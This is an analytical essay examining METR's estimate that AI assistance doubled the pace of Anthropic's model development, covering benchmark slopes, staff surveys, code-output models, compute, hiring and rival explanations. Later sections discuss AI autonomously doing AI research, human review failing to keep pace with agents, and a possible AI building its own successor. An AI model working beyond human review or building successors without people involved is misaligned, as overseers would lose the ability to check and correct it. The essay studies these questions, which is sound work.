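Hundreds of models help set the AECI's scale, but only a few determine Anthropic's slopes. The earlier trend in the Opus 4.7 system card is based on eight models. Some of the later points add little independent evidence of the trend because the models are closely related. Two unreleased models on METR's chart share their dates with public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying network. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the current pace.

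The individual scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ECI of 134.3, with an interval from 129.9 to 138.7. The public index rose by 20 points between the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024, and GPT-5, in August 2025. At that rate, the uncertainty in this score equals about three months of progress in either direction.

With so little data, an analyst can easily see a change of pace where there was none. Ho and colleagues simulated results in which progress never sped up, then searched for the best-fitting break. This method wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in as many as 54% under some conditions. They concluded that it is useful for flagging a possible acceleration but needs support from other evidence.

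METR's case is stronger than that error rate suggests. Anthropic had already reported a ratio of 1.86 in April, with a break at about the same time. The models that arrived over the next six months were a test of that result, and they kept to the faster pace. The similar change in Anthropic's public ECI scores is further evidence, though it draws on many of the same models.

Tuning to benchmarks is another possible source of error. A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a test, which raises its score more than its general ability. This inflates the slope ratio only if the tuning increased after October 2025, because a constant amount would raise earlier and later scores equally. Competitors cannot tune their models to Anthropic's private tests, but Anthropic can, and its staff see the results while they develop each model.

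The index also depends on which tests it includes. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two doubles the weight of its subject, even though the questions stay the same. An index made mostly of coding tests would show fast progress for a company that concentrates on coding. Developers also replace their tests as models improve, and dprkay suspects this may make the index rise in a straighter line than the underlying ability does.

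Progress on benchmarks can differ from progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the ECI estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect a slope ratio, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. If the same is true at Anthropic, its models' progress on everyday research may have sped up less than their progress on the AECI. Testing this would require measurements of real work from before and after October 2025.

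METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 allows for these problems, while the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes the error in a single calculation. The lower end of the overall range allows for a possibly slow baseline and for the smaller ratio among all developers. The upper end allows for recent progress that saturated tests may not measure, and METR thought Anthropic might be closer to automating its research than the scores suggest.

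The low end of the range is above 1.1, the lowest result among METR's alternative analyses, even though METR considered most of those analyses about as good as its main one. The benchmark scores alone give little reason to exclude a speedup that small. METR presumably excluded it because of the redacted evidence.

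## Staff testimony: how Anthropic researchers use Claude and how much faster they feel

To learn how Anthropic's researchers work, which benchmark scores don't measure, METR relied on its interviews and, as Lorica reports, on employee surveys. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done, and that people now try far more ideas with AI assistance.

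Suppose a researcher thinks an idea has a one in twenty chance of working. If each such idea takes two days to code, the researcher can expect to spend forty days coding per success. If Claude writes the code while the researcher does something else, trying these ideas takes very little of the researcher's time. But people tend to skip the ideas they think are least likely to work, so running five times as many experiments will probably produce fewer than five times as many improvements.

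### The work researchers hand to Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, held 53 interviews and studied records from Claude Code, the tool through which Claude writes and runs programs. Staff mostly used Claude to fix bugs and to understand existing code, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. They reported using it in 60% of their work and said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work it helped with.

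By spring 2026 staff were handing whole problems to Claude. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

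In April Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic lists these fixes among the jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, so the estimate doesn't measure time saved.

One employee said they had not personally written code for about five months. Another said that people come up with the ideas, and the models implement, test and evaluate them roughly ten times faster than before. Anthropic chose these remarks for a public essay, so they show how some people work but not how common it is.

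In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) count the hours worked across the company by AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Hiring more productive people cannot explain that rise, but employees may have adopted the tools just when they took on work suited to the tools.

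### How staff check the results

An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website, all of which the engineers who wrote the code had missed.

People still review code too, though they cannot keep up with the amount Claude produces. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work".

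Anthropic's staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as successful only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction.

This measure can rise because Claude makes fewer mistakes or because people notice fewer of them. The second possibility is more worrying in research than in product work, because a faulty experiment can produce a believable wrong answer, whereas a faulty product often crashes or draws complaints. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

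### The Slack polls

In October 2026, Anthropic staff answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Such a poll could give a distorted result for several reasons. Only people who see the message and choose to answer are counted, and enthusiasts may be more likely to answer. Slack shows everyone the reactions, so early votes can influence later ones. A few extreme answers can raise the average. If nine people vote for 5 and one votes for 75, the average is 12. Voters also have to imagine doing their job without AI, which is hard for someone who hasn't written code in months.

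Earlier surveys produced much lower numbers. Staff reported a productivity gain of 50%, or 1.5 times, in August 2025, and the median answer in March 2026 was about four times. Part of the rise may come from the wording. The March question asked how much more people produced on the projects they would have been doing anyway, which excludes work that became worthwhile only because Claude made it easy. The surveys are better evidence that the gain grew than of its size in any given month.

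METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. In its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. At least the calibration problem also applied to the Slack polls.

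Cotra thinks the 12-fold figure fits surprisingly well with the roughly tenfold uplift she derives from a model of research. The agreement only weakly supports either number, because her estimate is also very uncertain.

### What eight times as much code can imply

Anthropic's records of merged code, which don't depend on anyone's memory, show that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code before Claude Code appeared in February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure covers only code merged into production, so it leaves out much of the code closest to research.

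The amount of code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the code in the second quarter of 2026, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times as much as an engineer merged in 2024. People probably did not write all of that remainder by hand, because Anthropic says that its tracking misses some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes automatically generated files.

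In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated the researcher uplift that an eightfold rise in code could imply. Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to do everything in their jobs to get the same benefit without AI. Kwa concluded that it was probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5, but others at METR disagreed.

Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster coding, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for coding and five for reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI cuts the coding to half a day, the project takes 5.5 days and the researcher finishes 1.8 times as many projects. Even instant coding would only double the number of projects. If every project needs the same amount of code, total code can at most double too.

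Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, so they must have written more per project. Some of the extra code could be wasteful, but some can also replace other work. A researcher might test three designs instead of spending a day deciding which is best.

Kwa's simplest model allows for this by treating research output as a product of code and everything else:

output = code^a × other work^(1 − a).

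Here a is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, though he is quite unsure. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result depends heavily on a. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, the uplift is 2, and if they spent a quarter, it is about 1.7.

A more general version varies how easily code can replace other work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. With a at one half and code up eightfold, Kwa's equations give these results:

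| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 (the simplest model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The uplift is nearly the same whether code is a good or a poor substitute, because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need each hour of coding to be far more productive, which frees a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend much more of their time coding, so part of the extra code comes from extra hours and the speedup per hour is smaller.

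All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough middle value. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves a real increase of 4.4 times, which lowers the uplift in the simplest model to 2.1.

Kwa quotes an objection from Nate Rush, who suggests that AI code may be 1.5 times as wordy as human code and that about half of it may have very little value. Real output would then be about 2.7 times the old level, and the uplift only 1.6. On wordiness, Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of the code by late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and that newer models are not much wordier, so wordiness cannot explain most of the later rise to 8 times.

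That reply is weaker against the point about low-value code. As coding gets easier, people build more things they barely need, and Kwa has seen this at METR. His model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may write more code because it has become more fun. Anthropic's figure includes people who build products, so research may have gained less than the company as a whole. An uplift somewhat below 2 from coding alone therefore looks quite possible for the second quarter of 2026.

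The same model gives a reason to doubt the October polls. If all the uplift came from coding, a 12-fold uplift would require 144 times as much code, since 144^0.5 is 12. Either Claude had also made researchers much faster at their other work, which Kwa's calculation leaves out, or the voters overestimated the uplift.

### METR's trials of developer productivity

METR has direct evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. They believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

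The slowdown result is out of date, because the developers used models from early 2025 and many had little practice with such tools. The developers also overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5, and that tendency may have persisted. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, they would have been about 2.7 times faster in March 2026 and 8 times faster in October. This correction is crude, because experienced users of much better models could make larger or smaller errors.

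METR's follow-up trial had a different problem. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed tasks where AI would have helped most, and probably some of the heaviest AI users. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true effect. The problem will get worse as developers rely more on AI.

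As a cheaper alternative, METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared that with the time its staff spent. By this estimate, the tasks went roughly 1.5 to 13 times faster with AI.

This range depends on the language model's guesses, and it covers only work that people chose to do with Claude. If a task that took a tenth of someone's week becomes ten times faster, the week's work takes only 9% less time. Some of the tasks may also have been worth doing only because Claude made them quick.

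Respondents to a METR (2026) survey said that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. They estimated that it had raised the value 1.3 times by March 2025 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR thinks this may be because they had the earlier gap between belief and measurement in mind. Its first look at people's public output also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

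Respondents to METR's survey reported a doubling in the same month that Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain. Anthropic's staff had early access to a better model and were asked about output. A large increase in output may not bring a proportional increase in value, particularly if the additional tasks were optional.

### From faster researchers to better models

People can reliably report whether they still write code themselves and whether they now run experiments they once skipped. Anthropic's merge records and agent hours support what its staff say about these habits. Staff estimates of how long the same work would take without Claude are much less reliable.

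Scarce chips also weaken the link between faster researchers and better models. Suppose a team can code six experiments a week and has enough chips to run ten. If Claude lets the team code thirty, the team can still run only ten. It codes five times as fast but completes about 1.7 times as many experiments. As Brinsa points out, ten quick experiments can also produce nothing worth keeping.

One person METR interviewed said that hiring was probably the biggest factor in Anthropic's speedup. Researchers can see how quickly they finish their own experiments, but they cannot tell from that how much of a new model's improvement came from AI and how much from new colleagues.

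## Causal evidence: how much of the speedup is due to AI

METR faced the same difficulty for the company as a whole. The cleanest way to measure AI's share of the speedup would be to run two copies of Anthropic for a year, with the same staff, chips and plans, and let only one use Claude. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic gave its staff much better AI tools, but it also hired new researchers and introduced a larger family of models, while the whole industry was learning to get more out of reinforcement learning. Other AI companies make a poor control group because their researchers use AI too.

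Some questions about causes, including how much AI contributed, depend on judgment, but company records can settle others, such as how fast training compute grew.

### What METR means by 80%

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues quote its rough figure, "perhaps ≈80%", which METR called substantially uncertain. Brinsa describes the figure as METR's own subjective estimate.

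The 80% is a share of the extra speed, not of all progress. Suppose Anthropic's index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30. AI accounts for 12 of the 15 extra points, and other causes account for 3. Without AI, the index would still rise by 18 points a year. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 30/18, or about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues also reach.

That factor depends heavily on the total speedup. At the low end of METR's range, where Anthropic is improving its models only 1.3 times as fast as before, an 80% share means that AI multiplies the pace by about 1.2. At the high end, a threefold speedup, the same share means that AI multiplies it by about 2.1. A smaller share lowers the factor. If the pace exactly doubled and AI caused half of the increase, AI multiplies the pace by 1.33.

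The estimate applies to October 2026. METR thought factors other than AI probably played a large role when the pace picked up in late 2025. In its account, AI's share of the acceleration therefore grew between then and October 2026.

Anthropic's staff had seen the work first-hand but had no consensus on AI's share of the speedup. One, whom METR calls researcher L, told METR that their favoured explanation was a factor other than AI. dprkay quotes the remark, but Anthropic redacted the name of the factor.

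### Training compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and this is its firmest causal finding. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, and steady growth in compute produces a steady rise in capability. If compute tripled every year both before and after the change, it would contribute equally to the rate of improvement in both periods. Growth would have had to speed up, for example from threefold to ninefold a year, to double compute's contribution.

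A company can keep its total training compute on the old trend and still change how it divides that compute. Moving reinforcement learning from 5% to 50% of a fixed compute budget gives it ten times as much compute, which would speed up progress if reinforcement learning was the better use. METR could be more confident about this explanation than about other causes because Anthropic showed it how much compute went into pretraining and how much into reinforcement learning.

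### Hiring

By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring. One called it probably the biggest factor in the speedup, and the other called it one of the two biggest. METR chose which remarks to print, so they can't be treated as a survey. But METR had the headcount figures, and its 80% figure for AI's share leaves only about a fifth of the acceleration for hiring and all other causes.

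Hiring at the usual rate cannot explain a change of pace, for the same reason that steady growth in compute cannot. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by 1.5 to 2 times a year. If growth went from the bottom of that range to the top in October 2025, Anthropic would have a third more researchers a year later than the old trend predicts.

A formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a sense of what those extra people could add. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to relate improvements in method to the two things that produce them:

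pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

Software progress means better methods, not more training compute. With a third more researchers and the same chips for experiments, the pace of software progress rises by a factor of 1.33^0.55, or about 1.17. That is well short of a doubling and fairly close to the share METR leaves for causes other than AI.

The formula's main weakness here is that it treats all researchers as equal. A few exceptional hires could matter more than a hundred average ones, particularly if they already know which methods work. dprkay also stresses researchers' quality and notes that nobody can produce new experts quickly. The two researchers who credited hiring may have had particular colleagues in mind.

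### More compute for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train finished models, but it did not publicly rule out faster growth in the compute researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that faster growth in experiment compute could account for much of the speedup METR credits to AI.

The argument is that when Claude can code an experiment in minutes, researchers have many more ideas ready to test, so each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable. A sensible company would therefore give its researchers more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, if AI makes researchers four times as productive, software progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.1. If the company also quadruples experiment compute, progress speeds up by a further factor of 4^0.45, or 1.9, making it four times as fast overall.

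On a multiplicative scale, 55% of the credit goes to AI and 45% to compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that applying this split to METR's 80% estimate attributes 44 percentage points of the acceleration to AI and 36 to experiment compute. The remaining 20% is still attributed to other causes.

Some of METR's interviews fit this picture. Barlark quotes one researcher who said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" to see what works, and another who said that only "ideas & compute" hold them up now, not code. A team in that position would want more chips.

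Tadepalli tests the argument against several objections. Extra compute may get more expensive as a company takes it from customers or large training runs, in which case Anthropic would have added less of it. According to Barlark, AI's share of the combined effect reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling. Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips, but AI's share would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment. With researchers four times as productive, that would mean increasing experiment compute by a factor of about 1.5 instead of the ideal four. Tadepalli would be shocked if a leading AI company were that slow, because dividing up compute is one of its most important regular decisions.

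These are all inferences about what Anthropic should have done. The argument doesn't include a figure for how much experiment compute Anthropic actually added, and chips are scarce enough that the company may not have been able to add much.

Even if Anthropic did add the chips, the share of the speedup due to AI depends on which scenario without AI is used for comparison. In the fourfold example, removing AI but keeping the extra chips cuts the pace from 4 to 1.9 times the original. If AI had never arrived, Anthropic would not have bought those chips for its researchers either, and the pace would be back at 1. Under the second comparison, the whole speedup is due to AI, including the part that came from the chips. Barlark reports that Tadepalli's charitable reading is that METR counted this way.

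The second way of counting seems to better fit METR's question of how much faster Anthropic improves its models because of AI. Tadepalli's split matters more to someone who wants to slow progress by limiting chips, but it also shows a gap in METR's published reasoning. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, so it could probably have afforded far more experiment compute whether or not Claude had made its researchers faster. Any faster growth in experiment compute that would have happened anyway is a separate cause from AI assistance, and METR's statement about training compute does not rule it out.

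### Reinforcement learning and a slow earlier period

A new method can speed up progress without anybody working faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speedup happened because progress had become easier, citing reinforcement learning as the example. A method that starts with a small share of compute can grow very quickly at first, since even a tenfold increase uses little of the total compute. Growth has to slow once the method uses a large share. dprkay believes reinforcement learning has reached that point and that its share of training compute may be impossible to double again.

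A slow stretch before October 2025 would instead exaggerate the change. If the normal pace were 20 points a year and the baseline were 15, 5 of the 14 extra points since October 2025 would be a return to normal. That alone is 36% of the measured increase, more than the 20% METR attributes to everything except AI. METR may have allowed for this when it attributed 80% to AI, but readers cannot tell.

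METR lists both possibilities among the ways its assessment could be wrong. Bot Mutiny summarises the list:

- The true acceleration could be higher if Anthropic is closer to automating its research than the benchmark scores suggest.
- It could be lower if factors other than AI contributed more than METR thinks.
- It could also be lower if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow.

The second item would reduce only AI's part in the doubled pace, while the third would reduce the speedup itself. METR adds that the link between scores on well-specified tasks and real-world ability is uncertain.

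### The case for AI assistance

The public case that AI is the main cause rests partly on ruling out other causes. Training compute did not grow faster, and ordinary hiring seems insufficient to double the pace. The case also rests on visible changes in how people work. By mid-2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code, and researchers were running experiments they used to skip.

Ruling out other causes can show that AI produced the speedup only if the list of causes is complete, and this list has at least two gaps. Outsiders don't have figures for experiment compute and don't know what researcher L's factor is. The change in working habits shows that AI was doing a great deal of work, but it is weak evidence of how much that work improved the next model.

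METR had more evidence, but Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI now accounts for most of the faster pace. Cotra finds the conclusion convincing and builds on it, but she had not seen those reasons, so her agreement adds no evidence.

### nostalgebraist's objection

The best-developed public alternative comes from nostalgebraist, who thinks Anthropic may simply have reached a known gain later than OpenAI did. That gain is the one from training reasoning models with reinforcement learning on a large scale. The argument has four premises:

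1. In 2024 the best score on the public capabilities index began to rise about twice as fast. The rise was roughly steady before the change and roughly steady after it.
2. OpenAI's models produced that change. Anthropic's showed nothing similar at the time.
3. Anthropic's models went through a change of the same kind in late 2025, with a sudden doubling of the slope and a roughly straight line on either side.
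4. Reasoning training explains the change in 2024. Nobody credited AI coding agents with it, because the agents of that time were too weak.

If one cause explains OpenAI's speedup, the same cause could explain Anthropic's a year later. People who credit coding agents need a different explanation for each speedup, even though the two look just alike.

The argument also explains which company is ahead. Anthropic's slope was slightly steeper than OpenAI's before either company sped up, and it is slightly steeper now that both have. OpenAI pulled ahead after its speedup, and Anthropic then overtook it.

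### Epoch AI's study of the 2024 change

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, an April 2026 report by Epoch AI, provides good evidence for the first premise. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability. Some curves rose at a constant rate and others got steeper over time. Epoch AI fitted each curve only to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the results of models from the next six months, then added one more result to the earlier data and repeated the test. This is a fairer comparison than asking which curve fits all the data best, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly.

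Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

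The evidence for the fourth premise, about the cause, is less clear. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well as the two lines did. Epoch AI also warns that "reasoning" is a label for several changes that arrived within a few months of one another. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies let them use more compute on each answer.

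The dates do not line up exactly either. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the change in the index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and the change in METR's time horizons to October. Noise in the scores can shift an estimated date by several months, so the mismatch is only weak evidence against reasoning training as the cause. It may also mean that some of the 2024 speedup came from something else.

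When Epoch AI instead compared the two kinds of model directly, it found that the best reasoning models since September 2024 gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The first five record-setting reasoning models on its list are o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. OpenAI made all of them except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is Google's. This supports the premise that OpenAI drove the industry's best score after 2024.

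It is harder to establish that Anthropic had no speedup of its own in 2024. The data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, because Anthropic had released few models by then and each score has a wide margin of error. A modest speedup in 2024 could easily go undetected, and if there was one, Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 would resemble OpenAI's less closely.

### Replies to the objection

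METR already accepts part of this argument. According to Lorica's account of the assessment, factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025, when nostalgebraist's change of slope occurred, than they do now. The argument also fits the estimate Anthropic's staff gave in August 2025, when they put their productivity gain at 50%. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 1.5-fold gain in research labour makes software progress about 1.25 times as fast, before adjusting for people overestimating their own speed. Models released in late 2025 were built in the preceding months, so AI could hardly have doubled the pace at which Anthropic built them.

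Timing is also a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the change of slope. If reasoning training promptly doubles the pace, Anthropic's pace should have doubled that spring. But nostalgebraist's proposed cause is reasoning training *on a large scale*, and Anthropic could have started small. That is plausible, but the explanation then depends on when Anthropic scaled up, which the company has not made public.

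METR's main answer, as Cotra puts it, is that the pace may have picked up for a mix of reasons, but AI is probably most of the reason it is *still* this fast. Researchers who move faster also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so something has to sustain the faster pace. If reinforcement learning can no longer take a bigger share of the compute, its boost should be fading, yet Anthropic has not slowed down. AI assistance is the obvious candidate to have replaced that boost, because staff use of it grew severalfold over the same months.

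METR's account is possible but a little convenient, because it requires one cause to fade while another grows at rates that leave the total nearly unchanged. Anthropic measured a slope ratio of 1.86 in April 2026, and METR measured 1.9 in the autumn. A single lasting cause would explain the similar ratios more simply. OpenAI's experience also suggests that gains from reasoning can last, since the industry's best score kept rising in a straight line well after 2024.

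There is no coincidence if the pace was not constant. If dprkay is right that Anthropic reached twice the old pace only recently, progress sped up as Claude got better, which is what we would expect if AI were an increasingly important cause. There are too few published scores to tell whether progress followed this pattern or a single straight line.

METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers together is further, though weak, evidence against a pure catch-up story.

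If Claude helped produce the tasks that made large-scale reinforcement learning possible, part of the gain from reasoning training is itself due to AI. Reinforcement learning needs many tasks, each with a reliable way to score the result, and writing them is the kind of programming that Claude does well. dprkay points out that the timing of task suppliers' access to better models also matters.

nostalgebraist's objection therefore holds up well as an account of how the speedup began. It is weaker as an account of October 2026, but no public evidence refutes it. A reader without METR's access could reasonably put AI's share nearer half than 80%, with a wide margin on both sides. METR's higher figure may well be right, but the case for it depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

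### Data that would separate the explanations

Separate results for each stage of training would help most in telling whether the speedup comes from reasoning training or from AI helping with research. If reasoning training is the cause, the speedup should be concentrated in reinforcement learning, with pretraining methods improving at about their old rate. AI that helps with research in general should speed up both. The effect on pretraining would take longer to appear, and dprkay guesses the extra delay at three to six months. METR saw measures of both stages but could not publish a separate speedup for either. Outsiders can run a rougher version of this check using tests that developers do not train for, such as WeirdML.

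OpenAI is another useful comparison because it has already had its gain from reasoning training. If its slope changed a second time at about the point when its researchers began to rely heavily on AI, that change would be hard to attribute to reasoning training. If its pace didn't change despite equally heavy use of AI, nostalgebraist's explanation would look much stronger.

Figures on compute would test Tadepalli's argument. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their research is done by AI and how they allocate their compute, and gives a first set of Anthropic's own numbers. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures. To explain the speedup, though, the figures would have to start before October 2025 and separate experiments from large training runs. A single snapshot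 cannot show whether compute for either one grew faster than before.

Experiments could isolate the effect of AI directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had the same task of speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. The researchers randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of their own active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the assignment was random, better colleagues or a larger chip budget are unlikely to explain the difference.

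The pilot compares two models on one well-specified task, so the 1.8 is a gain over an older AI, not over working without AI. The pilot also measures only improvements to a program's speed, which is several steps short of showing an improvement to Claude. Anthropic could run a larger version by randomly assigning some research teams to use the previous generation of models for a month or two, then comparing how many improvements each team contributed to the next training run. That would slow some of its researchers while its competitors continued at their usual pace.

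## Evidence of autonomous research: what people still decide and what Claude does alone

AI could account for most of Anthropic's speedup without doing any research on its own. Cotra imagines each of the company's researchers in a time warp, living ten days for every day that passes outside. People would still do all the research, only faster. METR therefore had to look separately at how much Claude does alone, and its findings on that were much more modest than the doubled pace.

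According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that in the most important parts of model training, AI could not yet make contributions that were both highly significant and fully autonomous. This finding would still hold if Claude found a small improvement to pretraining by itself, or a large one with a researcher's guidance.

Researchers also told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. Brinsa places these signs in some parts of model training. Researchers can tell whether an agent finished a piece of work without their help, but their "soon" is less reliable because it is a forecast about models that nobody has built yet.

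### From assistance to a model that builds its successor

Anthropic divides its history into stages. From 2023, engineers copied snippets of code from chatbots. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Current agents run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic dates only "20XX?", agents build and train models themselves.

These stages describe what AI does. To judge how much control people keep, it helps to ask what a person still has to supply. Anthropic's description of a career there suggests a way to do this. A new employee gets a specified task, such as repairing an export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Applied to AI, the same idea gives a rough scale:

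| Level | What people supply | What AI does | Evidence at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | The goal, the method and most of the work | Writes fragments of code | Normal before 2025 |
| Delegated task | A goal and a way to check the result | Finds a method and carries it out | Common by mid-2026 |
| Delegated project | A problem and a scoring rule | Designs and runs a series of experiments | A published demonstration in safety research |
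| Setting direction | Approval, at most | Decides which problems deserve the chips | Early results on small decisions only |
| Building a successor | Nothing essential | Everything from the research plan to the finished model | None |

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes the top level as a system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He put the chance of one by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. His definition concerns ability, so a company could have such a system and still keep people in charge of it. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D, based on early results from a test by Epoch AI.

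*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, describes disagreement about where the use of AI in research is heading. Some observers expect full automation, with rapid gains in capability and weaker human understanding and control. Others regard AI as an ordinary extension of existing research software. A doubled pace of development fits either view, but evidence that Claude was setting research directions would be much harder to reconcile with the second.

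### Anthropic's demonstrations

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

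Speedups multiply, so a factor of 52 amounts to almost three fourfold gains in a row. A researcher who reached a factor of 4 in an afternoon would get further in a week, so the gap doesn't make Claude 13 times as good as a person. The possible gain also depends on how slow the starting code was. Anthropic's engineers have presumably spent years tuning the code that trains Claude, so a similar gain there is very unlikely.

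Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at this part of research. That seems fair for such a narrow job, which Claude does alone from start to finish. But people set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so Claude is still doing a delegated task.

Claude had more freedom in a safety research project that Anthropic published in April 2026. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. A group of Claude agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and tried again. The score measured how far they closed the gap between a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers:

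share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%. For example, if the floor were 60% correct answers and the ceiling 80%, the researchers would have brought the strong model to 64.6% and the agents would have brought it to 79.4%.

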